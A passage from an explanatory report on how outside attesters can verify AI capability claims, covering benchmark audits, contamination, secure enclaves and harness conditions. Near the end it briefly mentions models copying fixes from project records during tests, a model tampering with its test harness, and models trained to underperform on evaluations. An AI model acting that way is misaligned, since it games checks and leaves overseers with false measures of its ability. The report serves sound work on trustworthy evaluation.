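| Gap in the developer's declared set-up | Not needed | 1 (−2.2 to 4.2) | 17 (12.6 to 21.4) |
| Decision | Accept 72% | Adjust to 69% | Reject 84% |

C reported a 12-point lead over A, but under common conditions it scored 5 points lower. These intervals cover only the error from re-running a sample of this benchmark. Claims about other tasks of the same kind would need wider intervals.

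The rule is strict enough that an honest developer can fail it by chance. If the two runs disagree on a tenth of the tasks and there is no true gap, the attester will accept the score about 77% of the time. In the remaining cases, it should run more tasks before looking for a cause. With all 1,000 tasks, the chance of acceptance rises above 99%. An attester that could run only 100 tasks would have an interval of about 6 points either way and could never accept a score under this rule. If it instead accepted any score that didn't differ significantly from its own, it would miss a real 5-point exaggeration about two times in three.

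## Choosing and maintaining the benchmark

The worked example of developers A, B and C relied on the 1,000 tasks being sound. If the grading for a third of the tasks rejects correct answers, or if one developer has already seen the tasks, the score will be a poor measure of capability even if the attester calculates the interval around it carefully. Somebody has to build a sound set of tasks and keep it sound as models improve and questions leak.

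### Building the test

A benchmark for the claim that a model can fix faults in unfamiliar software, for example, could go through the steps below. Most of them appear in *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

1. Define the ability narrowly, and state what the definition leaves out. "Fixes reported faults in programs of over 10,000 lines, given the report and the code" is a definition, but "coding ability" isn't.
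2. List the kinds of task that the definition covers, such as crashes, wrong results and security holes, with each kind's rough share of real work.
3. Draw tasks at random within each kind. Choosing whatever a program can score easily will skew the test. Epoch AI, the nonprofit that maintains FrontierMath, admits to this bias in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check.
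4. Have outsiders try to break each task. They should check that the instructions are sufficient and that the scoring accepts every correct solution and no wrong ones. A cheap start is to score the official answers. When Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, did this with a widely used testing program, the official solutions to a mathematics benchmark got only about 70%, because of a bug.
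5. Measure people on the same tasks, with the same tools and time. Guesses are a poor substitute. Mathematicians who estimated how long Epoch's open problems would take warned that their figures might be no better than noise.
6. Spread the difficulty, so that weak models solve some tasks and the strongest models fail some.
7. Decide in advance when to replace tasks, and which ones to carry over into the next edition.

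### A test that rejects correct answers

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability that the claim is about. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding, partly lacked it. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a bug report from a public software project and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix.

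OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that asks for a diagram tool to take account of a certain kind of label in the code. The project's programmers had solved this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests load that function by name. The fault report never mentions the name, so a model that solves the problem correctly still fails unless it guesses the name or remembers it.

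Models may solve some tasks from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the task didn't state and the software version that introduced it, both apparently memorized from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Errors of this size could therefore hide half a year of progress or be mistaken for it.

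### What the audits found

| Benchmark | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Faulty tasks | Auditor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed | 82 | Competes on the benchmark and selected its tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 public tasks) | OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | Competes on the benchmark and had recommended it |
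| FrontierMath (350 problems) | Epoch AI, June 2026 | All tiers, first with AI and then by people | 147 | Epoch built it; OpenAI competes on it and paid for it |

Three experts checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. But when OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in 2026, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, it found serious faults in 82. At least 16% of the whole benchmark is therefore seriously flawed, and the share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

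OpenAI then told developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* credits it to the data company Scale AI. Within months, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives two counts of broken tasks: 200 from AI agents, whose findings a researcher reviewed, and 249 from software engineers, with five engineers reviewing each task.

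The best model passed 587 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks (80.3%). If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Some of these passes probably came from tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, but the engineers identified that as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, and the agents in about 30. The remaining passes required a good guess or some knowledge of the original fix.

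FrontierMath's errors were harder to find. Epoch AI had experts review every problem, then re-reviewed a random sample and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected edition came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. That is about eight times the earlier estimate, which suggests that the second human reviewers missed most of the errors the first had missed.

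OpenAI, whose models compete on these benchmarks, was involved in all three audits. It did the two coding audits itself, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists it as a partner for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. To its credit, OpenAI published evidence against its own model. But on SWE-bench Verified it examined the tasks that its model o3 failed, which works well for finding tests that are too strict but poorly for finding ones that are too lax. Removing only those tasks would also help models that fail the same tasks as o3. A neutral auditor would add a random sample of the tasks that models pass, and publish its verdict on every task so that rivals could dispute it.

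### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, its answers or close variants are in a model's training data. This can easily happen by accident. SWE-bench's tasks, for example, come from public code, which developers also train on.

An attester with access to the training data can search it for overlap with the benchmark. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes such a search by the developers of a small language model. They searched their training data for runs of 13 and 20 tokens from the benchmark questions, then grouped the questions by how much of each one matched. They counted a question as clean if less than 20% of it matched and dirty if 80% or more did. A model that does much better on dirty questions than on clean ones has probably benefited from seeing them in training. The larger of their two models may have gained slightly on DROP, a reading test, but it still scored 81.1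 on the 5,904 questions with no overlap. This kind of search misses paraphrases and translations, and few developers let outsiders search their training data.

An attester who can't inspect the training data can try to make the model recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Recitation proves that a model saw the task, but a model that can't recite a task may still have learned from it. The method also doesn't measure how much seeing the tasks raised the model's score.

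Testers can change the questions to measure how much training on a benchmark has raised a model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues trained dozens of small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the gain disappeared. The models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics they could apply elsewhere.

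The benchmark has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. An accidental leak would make up a far smaller share of a leading model's training data. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest in this experiment had only 344 million parameters, far fewer than current leading models. The threshold of 100 copies therefore can't be applied to a model like Astra.

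Training on the test at a later stage can raise scores with much less data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) further trained a finished model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on one mathematics competition but didn't change on another. The paper mainly argues that contamination detection methods are unreliable for models that reason at length before answering, so a clean result from one of these methods is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test.

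Models can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' records. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when it could not read those records and had restricted internet access. Cursor sells a competing model, but reported a similar drop for it.

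Fresh variants of the questions are probably an attester's most useful check for contamination, because they require no access to the training data and show how much contamination raises the score. Variants can accidentally be harder than the originals, so the attester should also run them on a model that predates the benchmark. If the older model scores the same on both versions and the model being evaluated scores 15 points lower on the variants, contamination is the likely cause.

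### Saturation and linking

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it can't separate them. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Astra solved 40 of the 41 scored problems. A much better model could solve only one more, and nobody could distinguish that from luck. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that contamination makes this worse, because only the few tasks that are still both difficult and unseen provide useful information.

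Epoch's newest replacement is at the other extreme. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives AI systems 68 unsolved problems to prove or disprove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%. A model somewhat better than Astra could easily get the same scores as Astra on both tests. The new set is also becoming less useful. Epoch AI records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October 2026. Developers may train later models on the published solutions.

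Replacing part of a benchmark every year avoids such jumps, but then a model's score depends on which edition was used. Epoch reran a selection of models on the corrected FrontierMath, and scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts. If a developer has withdrawn an old model, the attester can't rerun it and has to compare scores on the tasks that both editions share. Exam boards also use shared questions to compare candidates from successive years.

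Suppose each edition has 100 tasks and 40 of them are in both.

| | 40 shared tasks | 60 other tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old edition | 20 solved | 50 solved | 70% |
| Model B, new edition | 28 solved | 27 solved | 55% |

B looks worse, but it did better on the shared tasks, so the new edition must be harder. On those tasks A's odds of success were 20 to 20, or 1, and B's were 28 to 12, or 2.33. If B's advantage multiplies the odds by 2.33 on every task, its odds on the 60 tasks that only A took would be

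(50/10) × 2.33 = 11.7, which is a success rate of 11.7/12.7 = 92%.

B would then have solved about 55 of those 60 and scored about 28 + 55 = 83% on the old edition.

Forty shared tasks link the editions only weakly, since chance variation on them alone would allow anything from 49 to 58 of the 60. Leaks do more damage. If B had seen eight of the shared tasks in training and would otherwise have failed them, it is no better than A, and its true score on the old edition is 70%, not 83%. The shared tasks therefore need the strictest secrecy.

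FrontierMath's corrections left 203 problems unchanged, which is plenty for linking scores on the old and corrected versions, but only 31 are in Tier 4. Astra has solved nearly all of Tier 4, so its odds of solving a problem in that tier depend on one or two problems. A maintainer should introduce the next edition well before a model gets this close to a perfect score, perhaps when the best model passes 80%.

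### Who owns the benchmark

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The next month OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark when other leading models scored less than 2%. The funding became public only then. A contractor for Epoch complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

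OpenAI owned the 300 FrontierMath problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch promised a further 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also admitted that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

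The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and read those 50 questions. His objection was reasonable, since a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. Cheating this way would be laborious, though, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on any of the problems. OpenAI had promised not to, but only verbally, and a commenter on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted that promise in writing.

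In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer all AI companies equal access and name its funders before release. Epoch seems to have kept these promises for its newer benchmarks. The foundation Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of *Open Problems*, and any company can buy access to the checking software on the same terms. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes an editorial board that reviews proposed problems. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the problems for the Erdős set.

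OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original FrontierMath. Epoch also still works for the companies whose models it tests, and its 2026 partners include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. Donors pay for most of its work, and the foundation Coefficient Giving gave it a $22.7 million grant in October 2026.

It's hard to say how much OpenAI's access matters to Astra's score. Astra is strong at mathematics, since it solved two Erdős problems that had no known solution when Epoch chose them, but access may still have inflated its 10-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4. Epoch could check by comparing the two models separately on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and problems whose solutions it lacks. If Astra's lead is much larger on the first group, access probably helped.

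MLCommons, the industry consortium behind MLPerf, spreads control more widely. Its AILuminate benchmarks measure safety rather than capability, by testing how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, but a capability benchmark could use the same structure. MLCommons has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations, and relies on sponsors. The working group behind AILuminate draws on more than 80 organisations, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft take part, alongside universities, US national laboratories and critics of the industry such as SaferAI.

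With so many members, no single developer can shape the test to suit its own model. The developers could still agree on a test that is easy for all of them, as Europe's 2010 bank stress test was for banks. MLCommons' AILuminate page doesn't explain how the group votes, or whether developers must stand aside when a decision affects their own models. MLCommons keeps some prompts private. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues ran on a Google model, secure hardware hid the prompts from Google, although Google belongs to the working group and its staff helped write the paper. Members can therefore help decide which hazards to cover without seeing the private prompts.

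A capability benchmark could go further by having several developers and a public funder each pay a share while the maintainer owns the tasks. No developer could then shut the others out. But the maintainer would have no single rich sponsor, and FrontierMath is as large as it is because of OpenAI's money. Disclosing which developers have access to the tasks costs much less, but it only helps readers identify which scores to doubt. Disclosure would be more useful if the maintainer also published each model's score on the tasks its developer had never seen.

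Outside review of the items is the first safeguard to fund, because all three audits found many faulty tasks, whereas the effect of OpenAI's access is unknown and may be zero. Expert review before release missed most of these faults, so the maintainer should repeat the review every year and pay outsiders who find errors. AI now finds many faults that people overlook, but the best AI reviewers are also models that the benchmark tests, so the maintainer should use models from at least two developers.

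Using several benchmarks for each claim limits the damage when one fails, provided they were built differently. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both take tasks from the histories of software projects, and both had tests that were too strict. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that combines nine benchmarks and gives the five private ones 60% of the weight. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on another combined index, in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. An attester checking a claim about software would need two or three software benchmarks of different origin, and should publish each score next to the average.

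## Keeping the questions secret and proving which model was tested

An attester with a sound benchmark still has to run the model on the questions on somebody's computer. If it tests through the developer's interface, the questions arrive on the developer's servers in plain text. The developer can promise not to store them or train on them, but the attester can't check whether the developer kept that promise. If the attester runs the model on its own machines, the questions stay secret, but it needs a copy of the model's weights.

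The attester also needs to know which model it tested. When it tests through an interface that returns answers under a model's name, the developer could send its requests to a stronger version than customers get. A copy of the weights would let the attester confirm which model it ran, but not whether the developer sells that same model to customers.

### NIST's face recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps its test images secret by running developers' face recognition software itself. In its one-to-one test, the software compares two images to determine whether they show the same person. Developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to this test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

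The developer writes its program to fit an interface that NIST publishes, compiles it into machine code that people can't easily read, and sends NIST an encrypted and signed copy. NIST's harness feeds images to the program and records the output. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) limits the program, on one processor core, to a median of 1.5 seconds to extract the features of a standard-sized image and a tenth of a millisecond to compare two sets of features, so developers can't gain accuracy by using extra computing. NIST also fixes the error rate at which it compares programs. Biometric Update reports that Iris ID's program missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs when set to accept one false match in a million.

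In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST called testing on unseen images "the gold standard" because it leaves fewer opportunities to cheat.

The rules also make it hard to hide a bad result. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) bars anonymous entry and lets developers withdraw only until NIST receives their software. After that, NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name, with a version number that goes up by one at each submission. When NIST opened the test to continuous entry, developers could submit at most once every 120 days, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*. That limit allowed about three attempts a year, all public, unlike Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena.

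Because NIST holds the software, it can also rerun old programs if it finds an error in a test, and it runs each developer's two newest programs on any new set of images.

NIST doesn't check that the program it tested is the one on sale. Under the agreement, a submission doesn't have to be commercially available or used in a real system. A buyer has to rely on the seller to say which version is in the product.

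### Why AI developers keep their weights

NIST is now trying a similar arrangement for AI models. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which outsiders contribute unreleased data and developers volunteer their models. NIST (2026) plans to publish scores under each model's name, with a measure of uncertainty. It promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't classified. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three narrow image tasks, on quantum devices (641 trials), human genetic variants (10,000 trials) and public emergencies (3,000 trials). The only model listed at launch was an open-source model, "Example Model 1", so the launch didn't test whether a company would hand over secret weights.

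Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. Developers withhold the weights because they represent a huge investment, contain trade secrets and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The theft of a face recognition program would mostly hurt the company that made it, but someone who stole a leading model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and nobody could recall them. In its agreement, NIST promises to treat software with the care it gives its own confidential information, which is probably enough for a face recognition company but not for OpenAI.

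The size of AI models is also an obstacle. A face recognition program can run on a single processor core, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), holds 80 gigabytes, so the attester would need at least 13 just to load the weights. It would also need the developer's software for running the model across them.

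### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the computer's owner cannot read. Two parties who don't trust each other can both send secrets to it if they first agree on what its software will do with those secrets.

At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key, which stays inside it, and a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so a signature from a fake chip won't pass the check.

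Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. If a cloud company owns the computer, its staff could take out the memory and read it, but they would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encrypted memory doesn't protect the questions if the software inside sends them to the developer. The chip therefore measures the software by hashing each layer as it loads, from the start-up code to the application. It signs the list of hashes and gives it to anyone who asks. The signed list also contains a random number chosen by the person asking, so the owner can't replay an old list. It includes a fresh public key for sending encrypted data to that enclave.

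A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. The software's makers can solve this by publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. An attester can then read the code, compile it and compare the hash with the one the chip signed. It can also leave the check to someone it trusts, since one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

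Before releasing any data, each party checks the signature, the random number and every hash. If one of them is wrong, it sends nothing.

The developer may also want to hide the code that runs its model, and the attester may want to hide the code that scores the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

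### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested a private Google model in this way: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the company's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, first tested it with prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests were about safety, but the method would be the same for capability.

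The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried an earlier version in 2024, but they used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code.
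2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each asks the enclave for its signed hash and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the benchmark.
5. Each uploads its real code and data, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each reads and approves the other's code.
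7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it.

The pilot ran on one H100 and an Intel processor with encrypted memory, both in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

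Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. They took that figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the chips, and did not measure it in the pilot. They think human effort is now the larger burden, because the parties have to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code.

Their paper reports no scores and doesn't give the number of prompts. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets, but not whether a model scores the same inside an enclave as it does through its ordinary interface. AVERI could find out by taking some prompts that it no longer needs to keep secret and running them both ways.

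According to the paper, the pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list, and went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact operating system builds, because doing so requires private signing keys. Both sides relied on Google's services to sign and verify the enclave's report.

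Together, these gaps meant that the evaluators had to trust Google more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in the paper's abstract suggests. The enclave was supposed to hide the prompts from Google, but Google owned the computer, wrote code that nobody else could fully read and helped to verify the setup. There is no sign that it looked at the prompts. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, and Google was one of OpenMined's early funders. A stricter version would use another company's cloud and have the evaluator verify the chip's signature itself.

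### Checking the model that customers get

None of the seven steps compares the tested weights with those Google uses for its customers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does.

The evaluation runs in an enclave, which hashes the model, the test code and the questions. The enclave then signs a statement that ties those hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a public registry. The developer later loads its model into another enclave to serve customers. That enclave looks up the statement, hashes the model and shuts down if the hashes differ. Each answer comes with a signed record showing that the tested model produced it. A developer that secretly switched to a cheaper model could not produce these records.

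Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran it in Amazon's enclaves, which could not use a GPU, so they had to compress the model to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Compressed | Compressed | Full precision |
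| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU's.) Most of the extra cost therefore came from doing without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use, far more than Nvidia's 5%, but neither team measured it.

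The attester has to identify the exact version of a model because versions can score differently. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full one, though chance and a different limit on text length may explain part of the gap. The system allows a developer to have the compressed version tested and then sell the full one, with a signed record that the compressed version came from it. Developers also have a reason to test the full model and sell the compressed one, which is cheaper to run. A capability statement should treat the two as different models.

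The enclave would also have to hash the system prompt, the safeguards and the reasoning setting, since a developer can change them without changing the weights. Even a harmless edit to the system prompt would then cause a mismatch.

If a developer doesn't serve its models from enclaves, an attester can still check whether the product uses the model it tested by buying answers as an ordinary customer. It could write 1,000 new tasks, run them on both the tested model and the product, and then retire them, since the developer will have seen them. If the results differ on a tenth of the tasks, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the two scores is about 2 points, so the check would almost certainly detect a switch to a model 5 points weaker. The attester should buy through accounts that the developer can't recognise, and repeat the check without warning.

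### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a kind of hash that commits it to one set of weights. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

In the basic version, the proof shows which model gave the answers, but the developer runs the model and so has to see the questions. The proof is also very expensive to produce. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues described such proofs as orders of magnitude slower. If that meant only a hundredfold increase in cost, ARC Prize's $26,000 run of Astra would have cost $2.6 million. For now, a proof makes more sense for spot-checking a few answers than for a whole benchmark.

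### What secure hardware leaves open

Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a signature no longer proves anything. The lowest layers of the chip's own software are also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild and check them.

Researchers have broken enclaves several times. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of the computation, others interrupt the processor at chosen moments, and others interfere with how it addresses memory. Manufacturers release fixes, and an attester can refuse to use a chip without them, but this protects only against reported attacks.

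Running the same test on two makes of chip reduces the risk of faked results but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each make independently has a 5% chance of an unknown flaw. Faking matching results would require flaws in both, which has a probability of 0.25%. But a flaw in either is enough to leak the questions or the weights, and the chance that at least one is flawed is almost 10%, up from 5% with a single make.

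*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design that rival governments could trust. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second, open-design processor that checks and signs claims about the chip's work. If anyone tampered with the case, it would erase its keys. Nobody has yet solved all the technical problems.

The most pressing limit is probably size, because the models that most need attesting won't fit in an enclave until enclaves can span many GPUs. Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that GPU enclaves did not yet work across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The Gemini pilot used one GPU, and Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as future work.

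An enclave also can't undo an earlier leak, so it would not have helped with the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owned. MLCommons has 12,000 private prompts per language for its official AILuminate test, according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, but AVERI drew on a reserve that no model had ever processed. An attester should also use questions that no model has processed, because a question that has passed through an ordinary interface may already be in the developer's records.

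Tests of agents are harder to keep secret, because an agent that searches the web or downloads software has to send requests out of the enclave. A search query can give away the question, and if the model is Google's, the query may go straight to Google. For many coding tasks, the attester could load copies of the necessary pages and software into the enclave beforehand. That wouldn't work for a task that depends on live websites, so the attester would have to use each such task only once.

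Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make hacking tests safer, because if a model tampered with its harness, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. This seems too optimistic, because the chip measures software as it loads. They warn elsewhere that an administrator with a login could change the code after the enclave has issued its hash, and a model might do the same. An attester would need a separate system to watch the harness during the test.

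The signed hash also can't show that a model performed as well as it could. The model may have been trained to underperform on tests, which Petrie and colleagues regard as a very difficult open problem. In principle, secure hardware could show that no such training took place, but that is hard to do without revealing how the developer trains its models.

Finally, running a test in an enclave does not correct the test's faults, and secrecy makes them harder to find. The reviewers who audited SWE-bench and FrontierMath found faulty tasks because they could read them. A secret benchmark needs reviewers who don't work for any developer and can read every question under a confidentiality agreement. The attester should also publish each set of questions after retiring it, along with the models' answers, so that outsiders can check the old scores and look for faults that the next set might share.

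## Fixing the conditions under which the model is tested

An attester that knows exactly which model it is running still has to decide what software, tools and budget to give it. These choices can change the score more than a new generation of model does, so a score measures the model together with its test conditions. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under different test conditions.

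### Astra's two scores

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A game can take hundreds of moves, so what the model can remember from one move to the next matters a lot.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when ARC Prize's standard harness ran Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation rather than cutting off the start. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

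ARC Prize had kept its harness simple to make comparisons fair and weaknesses easy to see. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published five weeks after OpenAI's post, gives the full results for Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

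| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. Changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, probably because that is the Adapter score at maximum effort in the table. OpenAI therefore seems to have switched to the best-scoring effort level before publication.

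ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores and label each one. This seems right, because neither score is the true one, and comparing two models is misleading only when their scores come from different harnesses. Astra beat Sol by 55 points when both used the Standard harness. When both kept their reasoning and used compaction, the gap was about 62 points, although Sol's score there comes from the public games, which seem to be easier. The widely reported gap of 92 points compares Astra's 99.9% on the Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

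OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use its settings, because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use them too. The company gains from the higher scores, but its argument is sound for claims about its own products. The argument is weaker for comparisons between companies, since a rival's model may need quite different settings to perform best.

### Choosing each condition

In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends test conditions that depend on the claim being tested. To show what a model can do, OpenAI says, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably have. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a small set chosen beforehand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says that evaluators may vary the prompts and settings when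 they want each model's best performance, but should always score every model's answers in the same way.

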